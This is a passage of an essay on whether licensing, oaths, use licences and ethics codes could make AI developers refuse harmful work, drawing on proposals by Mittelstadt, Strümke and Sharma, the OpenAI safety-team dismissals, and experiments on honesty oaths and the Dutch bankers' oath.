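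The claim about methods is now the most outdated. In 2019 nobody had a proven way to turn a principle such as human oversight into a requirement that a product could fail. Now outside evaluators investigate incidents, and OpenAI said in October that when it replayed the Hugging Face breach, its new monitors flagged it more than 30 hours ahead. That is a real test, although OpenAI already knew about the breach. Nothing similar exists for fairness or dignity, which Mittelstadt called essentially contested because reasonable people disagree about what they mean.

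His last claim still holds for individuals. The European Union's AI Act places duties mainly on the companies that supply and use AI systems. A professional association can expel a negligent developer, but expulsion doesn't stop the developer from taking another job. Mittelstadt thought it odd that states license the people who provide a public service but not the people who build systems to replace them. He suggested starting with licences for developers of high-risk systems, such as facial recognition for the police.

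### Why refusing alone fails

Strümke, Slavkovik and Madai (2021) begin *The social dilemma in artificial intelligence development and why we have to solve it* with a scenario based on what developers had told them at conferences. A company's developers discover that the hiring tool they are building discriminates against minorities. Correcting the fault might make the tool perform worse. The developers tell their managers, who may be indifferent and may even threaten to replace them.

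Strümke and her colleagues call this a social dilemma. Society would do best if every developer refused such work, but individual developers don't refuse because they would lose too much. One developer's refusal also achieves little, because the company can find somebody else.

In an example with invented numbers, two engineers can each release a harmful product, and the company needs only one of them to agree. Keeping the job is worth 10 points. If the product is released, each engineer loses 4 points because they live in the society it harms. If one refuses and the other agrees, the company dismisses the first and gives the second a bonus worth 5. If both refuse, the company has to fix the product and both keep their jobs. Under an enforced code, the company can't dismiss anyone for refusing, and an engineer who agrees loses a licence worth 20.

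| Illustrative payoff to one engineer | Colleague agrees | Colleague refuses |
|---|---|---|
| No code: agree | 6 | 11 |
| No code: refuse | −4 | 10 |
| Enforced code: agree | −14 | −9 |
| Enforced code: refuse | 6 | 10 |

Without a code, each engineer does better by agreeing, whatever the other does, so both agree and get 6 each, although they would get 10 each if both refused. The code makes refusing the better choice whatever the other engineer does.

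Without the bonus, an engineer who expects the colleague to refuse does better by refusing too, with 10 points against 6. A refusal pledge might then be enough, because it only has to convince each engineer that the others will refuse. Once companies reward people for breaking the pledge, it is no longer enough, and somebody has to punish those who break it.

The punishment can be much milder if refusers are safe from dismissal. To make refusal the better choice in every case, the expected penalty has to exceed 10 points when the company can sack refusers, but only 1 point when it can't. If a licence is worth 20 points, a board would have to catch more than half of all offenders when refusers can be sacked, and just over one in twenty when they can't. Since no board catches most offenders, a licensing scheme without job protection would probably fail.

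Strümke and colleagues want a mandatory licence for everyone who develops medium- or high-risk AI. National organisations would keep a register of developers and maintain the professional code. Employers would then struggle to replace a developer who refused to do something, because every possible replacement would follow the same code. A company that slows down alone may lose its market, but this dilemma would disappear if no company could find developers willing to do the work. Strümke and colleagues admit that the effect might be weaker than they expect and that nobody can test it in a controlled trial. Their argument also depends on the licence covering everyone who could do the job.

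### Sharma's licensed profession

The most detailed plan for such a profession is an American one, Sharma's *AI's Hippocratic Oath* (2025), which would require a licence for engineers who build commercial AI products. Academic researchers and open-source contributors would not need one, just as a physician who studies a new treatment in a laboratory isn't practising medicine. The exemption for open source looks harder to defend now that anyone can download a highly capable model, though a company that released one commercially would presumably still need licensed staff.

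A federal board would issue the licences, because AI products cross state lines. Congress would create the board by statute and reserve seats on it for members of the public. The board would decide which work counts as AI engineering, including whether compiling training data or testing models does.

Sharma wants the board and professional associations to write standards far more detailed than any existing code for AI. Her model is the American Psychiatric Association's manual of mental disorders. Thousands of experts spent six years on it, reviewing the literature, testing draft criteria in the field and inviting public criticism.

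Colleagues or members of the public could report an engineer to the board for, say, failing to check training data for privacy violations. The board would investigate and, in serious cases, hold a formal hearing with a right of appeal. Penalties would range from censure, fines and compulsory training to suspension or loss of the licence. Gams's oath, under which colleagues would drive offenders out, has none of these safeguards.

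Mittelstadt had observed that people can rarely trace a fault in an AI system to one person. Sharma responds with the case of the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City, where a walkway collapsed in 1981 and killed 114 people. The main engineer had verbally approved an unsafe change, but argued that a colleague was responsible for that part. The American Society of Civil Engineers' conduct committee disagreed and ruled that the engineer who puts their seal on the final design is responsible for all of it. Sharma would apply the same rule to whoever gives final approval to an AI product. An engineer ordered to release a model that switches off its monitor would then have a strong personal reason not to sign.

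Malpractice law would allow that engineer to refuse without resigning. A hospital can't order a doctor to see twice as many patients if doing so would lower care below professional standards. Similarly, if the profession prohibited the open release of highly capable models, Meta could not make its engineers release one. Sharma expects employers to pay for malpractice insurance, which would give them a reason not to issue such orders.

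Courts would judge engineers by customary care, the practice that responsible experts in the field accept. This protects an engineer with an unusual but respectable opinion, but it could also protect a manager who releases a model despite its failed tests. If some respected engineers would have released it too, the release is not malpractice, and an engineer who refuses has no professional rule to cite. The strength of the right to dissent therefore depends on the professional standard for the particular issue.

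In October 2026 Sharma told Gosier that this was "not a quick fix, like passing a law". She said the engineers who build the products first needed to be able to meet freely, share information and gain skills, because that is how professions develop.

### The OpenAI dismissals

In early October 2026, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety team, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and programme manager Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face breach. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, the evaluation group that OpenAI had asked to audit the incident independently.

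OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It told Forlini it had found a pattern of misconduct but gave no details. According to ABC News, the company also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

The researchers gave different accounts. Korbak said OpenAI told him the reason was how he had communicated with METR, but would not put this in writing. He said that talking to METR was his job. Wang said the company accused her of accessing an executive's email. By her account, OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting, and its IT staff had not completed her request to remove it. Balesni believed that the three lost their jobs for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. In a joint letter, they denied leaking concerns to the press about monitoring one of OpenAI's models.

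Later reports said that OpenAI had checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages turned on in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research. The three say they never shared confidential information with anyone outside the company. According to Constantin, the members of Congress asked OpenAI what the three had shared, with whom, and why it was grounds for dismissal. They also asked the company to promise not to fire people for sharing safety information.

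The public evidence doesn't settle which side is right. But neither side describes an engineer refusing an order, so a right to refuse would not have helped. The researchers needed a clear rule on what staff may tell an outside auditor, written reasons for their dismissal, and a hearing where somebody other than their employer could examine the messages. Sharma's proposal would meet part of this need, since engineers could cite professional standards to demand the right to share safety information. A board might still have found against the researchers. Doctors and lawyers have strict duties of confidentiality too, and a company must be able to dismiss people who really do mishandle its secrets.

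Wang, as a programme manager, probably would not have had a licence. Korbak and Balesni might not have had one either, because Sharma leaves open whether testing counts as AI engineering. A licence only for people who build models would leave out many of the people whose job is to find their faults.

### The record and the objections

Mittelstadt noted that earlier proposals to license computing professionals had made little progress. In the United States, Texas became the first state to license software engineers in 1998. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), one of the field's largest professional bodies, came out against licensing in 1999. The next year it withdrew from a joint project with the IEEE Computer Society because it thought the project was leading towards licences. The ACM argued that knowledge of how to build reliable software was too immature, so a licence would give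 the public false assurance. A national licensing exam began in 2013, but only 81 people took it before the organisers ended it in 2019.

Those 81 candidates are poor evidence about a mandatory licence, because hardly any software engineers were required to have a licence. Texas, like many states, exempts employees who work on their employer's products. The low number does suggest that AI developers won't bother with an optional licence.

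The ACM's objection applies even more strongly to AI, where methods change within months. Sharma replies that medicine also uses drugs without always knowing why they work, and that standards can at least forbid the worst practices. Her reply seems right for a short list of prohibitions but is less convincing for the long manual she prefers, because a manual that took six years to write and came out in 2026 would have been started when GPT-3 was new.

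Licences also keep people out. Sharma concedes that nearly a third of American workers are in licensed occupations, and that cosmetologists need on average ten times as many days of training as emergency medical technicians. She replies that critics generalise from the silliest examples and that licences make most sense where customers can't judge the quality of the work. AI fits that description, but self-taught people have done well in the field, and an expensive qualification would exclude some of them.

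Professions also tend to protect their own members. Sharma would give the public seats on the board, fund it properly and perhaps let the Federal Trade Commission enforce the standards. She also relies on a 2015 Supreme Court ruling against North Carolina's dental board, which opened state licensing boards to antitrust claims unless the state actively supervises them. These measures address engineers protecting each other, but a greater danger in AI is probably that companies would capture the board, since they employ many of the experts it would need. Strümke and colleagues foresee large companies sponsoring the organisations that write the codes. Mittelstadt argued that focusing on unethical individuals draws attention away from unethical businesses, so he wanted rules for organisations as well.

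Foreign competition limits the effect of any national licence. Sharma herself told Gosier that the United States won't slow down unless its rivals agree to, since comparably powerful models are coming out of China. Congress could require a licensed engineer's approval for every product sold in America, including foreign ones, but it could not stop Americans from downloading a foreign model.

The most recent objection is that AI models now write much of the code. Strümke's argument depends on the company being unable to replace someone who refuses, but in 2021 the replacement was another person. A company whose AI agents can finish the job may not need another person. A licence to write code would therefore protect very little. A licence to approve releases would be more effective, because the law could require a human signature. But the person signing would be responsible for far more code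 than anyone could read, and would rely heavily on the tests.

### Licences on the software itself

A use licence relies on existing copyright law, so it needs no new board or statute. Copyright lets the owner of a program forbid others to copy it. An open-source licence lets everyone copy it on modest conditions, such as keeping the copyright notice. A use licence adds conditions about what people do with the program. Anyone who breaks them is supposed to lose the permission to copy, so any further copying infringes copyright.

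The programmer Coraline Ada Ehmke published the Hippocratic License in 2019, when software developers were protesting against the use of their code by US immigration authorities. She took the permissive MIT licence and added a ban on uses that harm people in violation of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Responsible AI Licenses apply the idea to AI models by listing forbidden uses. The licence released with the image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022 forbids, among other things, exploiting minors, giving medical advice and making fully automated decisions that damage a person's legal rights. Anyone who passes on the model, or an altered version of it, must impose the same restrictions on the next user.

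Usually only the copyright owner can sue over a breach of a software licence. Version 3 of the Hippocratic License, from 2021, tries to extend that right to people harmed by a breach. If courts accepted this, people affected by a system would have their own claim, although they would still not be owed a fiduciary duty.

American courts have given these licences only partial support. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008) a federal appeals court held that breaking the conditions of an open-source licence can infringe copyright. But in *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010) another held that the condition must relate to one of the owner's exclusive rights, such as copying. Someone who lawfully copies a program and later uses it for surveillance may therefore have broken only a contract, which usually carries weaker remedies. Enforcement is even less certain for model weights, because they are numbers produced by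 training and it is unclear whether copyright covers them. No court appears to have enforced the ethical restrictions in either kind of licence.

The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source, does not accept such terms. Its definition forbids discrimination against people, groups or fields of endeavour, and gives business and genetic research as examples of fields that a licence may not exclude. Such terms would also be impractical, because a program may contain hundreds of components by different authors, and its users could hardly comply with the moral views of every one.

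The Hippocratic License has remained rare. Responsible AI Licenses spread further, to about 40,000 software and model repositories by the end of 2023, according to a count by Daniel McDuff and co-authors. That count overstates support for the licences, because people who adapted a popular model such as Stable Diffusion had to keep its restrictions. Some developers have since dropped use restrictions. The Chinese company DeepSeek put them on its earlier models but released R1 in January 2025 under the MIT licence, which has none.

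Software licences that restrict use do little to help an engineer whose manager orders a release, because the company normally owns the copyright in its employees' work and chooses the terms. Independent developers can set any conditions they like, but they have to discover breaches themselves and pay for lawyers.

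## Whether oaths, pledges and ethics codes change conduct

An oath would not need licences or lawsuits to enforce it if people kept a solemn promise for its own sake. Economists and psychologists have tested whether they do, mostly in short experiments with small sums of money.

### Medical students and the Hippocratic oath

Doctors in Germany no longer have to swear the Hippocratic oath to get a licence. Kesternich, Schumacher and Winter (2015), in *Professional norms and physician behavior*, tested whether reading the oath makes future doctors less selfish. They recruited 132 medical students in Munich to play online games for real money. All the students first filled in a questionnaire. For 37 of them, chosen at random, it ended with the modern version of the oath, the Declaration of Geneva, and a question about how important it should be for doctors today. The other 95 were not shown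 the oath.

In the first four games, students started with 15 tokens and could give up to ten to another student, Amnesty International or a children's hospice. In the 2014 working paper, students who had read the oath gave an average of 48 per cent of the maximum, compared with 33 per cent for the rest. The difference was largest when tokens were worth least to the recipient. Oath readers then gave 81 per cent more than the others, compared with 25 per cent more when tokens were worth most.

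In the other eight games, three additional players paid for whatever the recipient received, as insured people pay for a patient's treatment. Oath readers again provided more, by about 25 per cent. In six of these games, the students making the decisions also profited from providing more. The difference was not statistically significant in the last three games, including the two in which the students had nothing to gain. Kesternich and colleagues suspect that the effect of reading the oath was wearing off, although the whole session took only about 15 minutes.

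The Declaration tells doctors to put the patient first and doesn't mention whoever pays, so perhaps the students simply followed it. An AI oath that puts the user first could have the same fault, since AI systems often affect people who never use them.

The experiment did not test oaths directly, because none of the participants swore one. Its comparison group read nothing about ethics, so a paragraph about kindness might have worked just as well.

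### Swearing to tell the truth

In *Truth Telling Under Oath*, Jacquemet, Luchini and colleagues (2019) asked people to swear an oath. In their experiment in Montpellier, a computer rolled a die and showed the result only to one participant, the sender, who then reported a number to another, the receiver. The receiver picked a number, and both players' pay depended on whether it matched the roll. Only the sender knew who would gain from a wrong guess.

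Before entering the room, half of the 240 senders received a form on which they could swear on their honour to "tell the truth and always provide honest answers". They were free to refuse, but 115 of the 120 signed. The high number matters because the experiment could not have measured the oath's effect if only honest people had signed. Half of all the senders read instructions that called a false message a lie, and the rest read neutral instructions. Each sender made four choices. In a second experiment, 224 new senders made one choice each.

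| Share of messages that were lies | No oath | Oath |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral instructions, four choices | 34.2% | 30.4% |
| Instructions that mention lying, four choices | 25.4% | 17.1% |
| Neutral instructions, one choice | 43.9% | 27.3% |
| Instructions that mention lying, one choice | 33.3% | 12.7% |

In the first experiment, the oath made a statistically significant difference only when the instructions explicitly mentioned lying. There it cut lying by a third, from 25.4 to 17.1 per cent. The fifty per cent reduction given in the paper's abstract holds only in comparison with people who had neither the oath nor the explicit instructions. In the second experiment, the oath reduced lying under both sets of instructions, and by more than half under the explicit ones.

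Senders with neutral instructions seem to have lied knowingly. Those who lied under oath took a median of 37 seconds to decide, compared with 31 seconds for liars who had not sworn an oath. Jacquemet and colleagues infer that these people felt conflicted but took the neutral wording as a sign that lying was acceptable. Managers can give the same impression, for instance by treating a misleading safety report as a matter of presentation.

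The oath also discouraged lies that would have helped both players. With the explicit instructions, the share of senders who told such a lie fell from 60 to 36.7 per cent. People under oath seem to follow a clear rule better than they pursue a good outcome, which gives some support to the view that signers should name what they refuse to do.

Some people don't respond to an oath. In the tax games reported in *Who'll stop lying under oath?* (Jacquemet, Luchini and colleagues, 2020), an oath reduced the number of partial liars but not the number of chronic liars. An AI oath would probably have the least effect on the developers people worry about most.

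*Effectiveness of ex ante honesty oaths in reducing dishonesty depends on content* (Zickfeld and colleagues, 2025), by far the largest trial, compared 21 differently worded honesty oaths with no oath. A group of 44 researchers proposed and selected the texts, and 21,506 people in Britain and the United States played an online game in which they could gain by evading tax. Ten oaths significantly raised tax compliance, by between 4.5 and 8.5 percentage points, while the other eleven did not. Ten successes are unlikely to be luck, since only about one in twenty ineffective oaths would pass the usual statistical test.

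Experts and laypeople tried to predict which oaths would work best, and both groups failed, though the experts came closer. Zickfeld and colleagues also found little evidence for moderators, factors that explain when an oath works better. Drafters of an AI oath therefore can't rely on their own sense of which phrases will influence people. They could test several versions on a few thousand volunteers before asking anyone to swear one.

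### The signature at the top of the form

A famous result about honesty promises turned out to be false. In *Signing at the beginning makes ethics salient* (2012), Lisa Shu, Nina Mazar and three colleagues reported that people are more honest if they sign a declaration of honesty before filling in a form than if they sign it afterwards. In one laboratory experiment, 37 per cent of those who signed at the top overstated their results, against 79 per cent of those who signed at the bottom. In a field experiment with more than 13,000 car insurance policies, customers who signed at the top reported driving about 10 per cent more than those who signed at the bottom, even though higher mileage would raise their premiums.

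In 2020 the same five researchers and two others reported that they could not replicate the finding. They repeated the laboratory experiment with 1,235 people and ran five variations on it, and the position of the signature made no difference. The following year, three outside researchers who write the blog Data Colada showed that somebody had almost certainly fabricated the insurance data. The recorded distances were spread evenly between zero and 50,000 miles, a pattern no real group of drivers would produce. The journal retracted the 2012 paper that September.

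The replications compared two positions for a signature, so they don't show that promising has no effect. But they are a good reason to distrust large effects from small samples. The original laboratory study found a difference of 42 percentage points, about five times the effect of the best oath in the trial with 21,506 people.

### Codes of ethics

*Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) tested the ACM's code of ethics on 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers. Participants imagined that they had just joined a company as lead developer and said what they would do in 11 situations, most based on real dilemmas. About half were told that the company's culture rested on the ACM code, and read a short version of it. The rest were told only that the culture rested on strong ethical standards.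 The two groups' answers did not differ significantly in any situation.

One situation resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which the company's cars ran software that detected emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. Among the professionals, 21 of the 49 who had read the code of ethics were willing to write such software, as were 21 of the 56 who had not. None of the 19 students who mentioned the Volkswagen story would have written it, compared with 12 of the other 44. McNamara and colleagues suggest that notorious cases may influence developers more than a code of ethics does, although students who follow the news may differ from their classmates in other ways.

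The study can't rule out a modest effect. With about 50 professionals in each group, it could reliably detect only a difference of more than 25 percentage points on a question that split respondents evenly. The comparison group had also just heard about strong ethical standards, which may have had some of the same effect as the code. Questionnaire answers are also an imperfect guide to conduct, because respondents don't face the pressure of a manager waiting for a release.

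Research on company codes is just as divided. In *The Effectiveness of Business Codes* (2008), Muel Kaptein and Mark Schwartz reviewed 79 studies. About 35 per cent of the studies found that codes worked, 16 per cent found a weak effect, 33 per cent found none and 14 per cent had mixed results. One study found that a code could do harm. The studies used different definitions and methods, so their results can't be combined into an average effect.

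In a later review, *Bad apples, bad cases, and bad barrels* (2010), Jennifer Kish-Gephart, David Harrison and Linda Treviño combined the results of many earlier studies. They found that having a code made no detectable difference to conduct once they allowed for other influences, but that people behaved better in organisations that enforced one. This supports the argument that promises need sanctions, though organisations that enforce their codes may also have better managers, which could partly explain the result.

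### The Dutch bankers' oath

The Netherlands has tried an oath with enforcement on a large scale. The government wanted to restore public trust in banks after the 2008 financial crisis, and from 2013 the law required senior executives and supervisory board members at financial institutions to take an oath, as DutchNews' *Bankers must uphold oath of integrity, says finance minister* (2016) recounts. Since 2015 everyone who works for a Dutch bank, about 69,000 people, has had to take it. They promise, among other things, to balance the interests of customers, shareholders, employees and society while making the customer's interests central. The Council of State, which advises the government on legislation, warned that an oath for so many different employees could become routine.

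Anyone can report a bank employee to the Foundation for Banking Ethics Enforcement, which runs the banks' disciplinary system. Its general director can reject the report, drop the case after an investigation, offer a settlement or bring a complaint before a disciplinary committee. The employee can appeal the committee's ruling. Penalties include reprimands, fines and bans on working in banking, and normally stay for three years on a register that banks can check when hiring.

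In *Evaluatie tuchtrecht bankmedewerkers*, an evaluation the foundation commissioned, Herregodts, Winter and colleagues (2024) counted 1,296 reports, 54 settlements and 214 committee rulings between 2015 and 2023. Of the rulings, 76 came from a single affair in which staff had copied customers' signatures. Of 141 other published rulings, 42 concerned employees who had looked at customers' data without a business reason. Fines in published settlements ranged from €50 to €750.

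The system depends heavily on employers. Customers and other outsiders made 905 of the reports, but 95 per cent of the reports that led to a complaint came from banks. One large bank has filed 215 reports and another has filed five, probably because the banks differ more in their willingness to report than in their employees' honesty. In 114 of the 141 rulings, the employee had already left the bank. An AI tribunal that relied on companies in this way would hear about engineers who broke company rules, but seldom about managers who ordered a risky release.

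It also judges only individuals. In 2018 about 220 reports arrived after the press covered a bank's penalty for breaking the law against money laundering, but the committee can't hear a case against a bank. The finance minister answered that regulators and the civil courts could deal with banks. Mittelstadt's worry that a focus on unethical individuals distracts from unethical businesses seems to apply here.

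It is hard to tell whether the bankers' oath deters misconduct, because nobody knows how many violations go unreported, and every bank employee has to swear it, which leaves no unsworn colleagues for comparison. DutchNews reports that Tom Loonen and Mark Rutgers interviewed 800 bankers early on and found that trust in the oath did not seem to be very high.

Weitzel and Kirchler (2022), in *The Banker's Oath And Financial Advice*, studied conduct directly by sending mystery shoppers to 201 branches of two large Dutch banks. Each shopper wanted to borrow €8,000 for a car but had €12,000 in savings. Paying from savings would leave €4,000, more than the reserve of about €3,800 that a well-known Dutch budgeting tool recommended, so a loan would mainly benefit the bank. In a third of the visits, the shopper first mentioned the bankers' oath and asked what it was for. In another third, the shopper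 first asked how the bank protected its customers' interests. In the rest, the shopper went straight to the question about the car.

Without a reminder, 46.3 per cent of the advisers recommended the loan more strongly than the savings, compared with 29.9 per cent after the question about the oath. The figure was 35.8 per cent after the question about customers' interests, which was not significantly different from no reminder. The average strength of the advice in favour of the loan hardly changed, but neutral advice rose from 4.5 to 17.9 per cent of visits. Some advisers apparently stopped pushing the loan but did not recommend the savings instead.

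All these advisers had already sworn the oath, so the experiment measures the effect of a reminder, not of the oath itself. It also can't separate conscience from fear, because an adviser who hears a customer mention the oath may remember a promise or may realise that this customer knows where to complain. The shoppers rated the advice themselves. They did not know the purpose of the study, but they knew which question they had asked, which may have influenced their ratings.

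### How far the findings apply to AI developers

The honesty experiments give the most support to a promise to report test results truthfully, because a developer who has run a safety test knows the result, just as a sender in the die game knew the number. They give much less support to a promise to avoid harming humanity. Developers who must decide whether to release a model don't know what harm it will do, so two equally sincere developers can disagree. A developer who wants to launch can also find an innocent description of the decision, as the senders with neutral instructions apparently did.

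The effect of a promise may also fade quickly. The medical students' generosity may have faded within a quarter of an hour, and the Dutch advisers changed their advice when a customer had just mentioned the oath. If promises work mainly while they are fresh, a graduation ceremony will have little effect on an engineer in mid-career. Canadian engineers wear their rings as a reminder, though people easily stop noticing something they wear every day. A short declaration before each safety report would be closer to what the experiments tested.

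People who volunteer for a pledge may also differ from those who don't. Nearly everyone signed in Montpellier, but engineers who sign a pledge against autonomous weapons probably disliked such work already, so their later refusals would be weak evidence that the pledge had an effect. None of the studies described here followed people who had taken a science, engineering or AI pledge, and counts of signatures don't show whether signers changed their conduct. A university could learn more by offering an oath to randomly chosen graduating classes and comparing their careers with those of the other classes ten years later.

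The experiments also put very little pressure on participants, who gave up a few euros at most and had no orders to lie. An engineer who refuses to release a model may lose a salary. The Dutch advisers were closest to the engineer's position because their employers profited from loans. Three in ten still favoured the loan, even though they had sworn to make the customer's interests central, a tribunal could punish them, and a customer had just reminded them of the oath.
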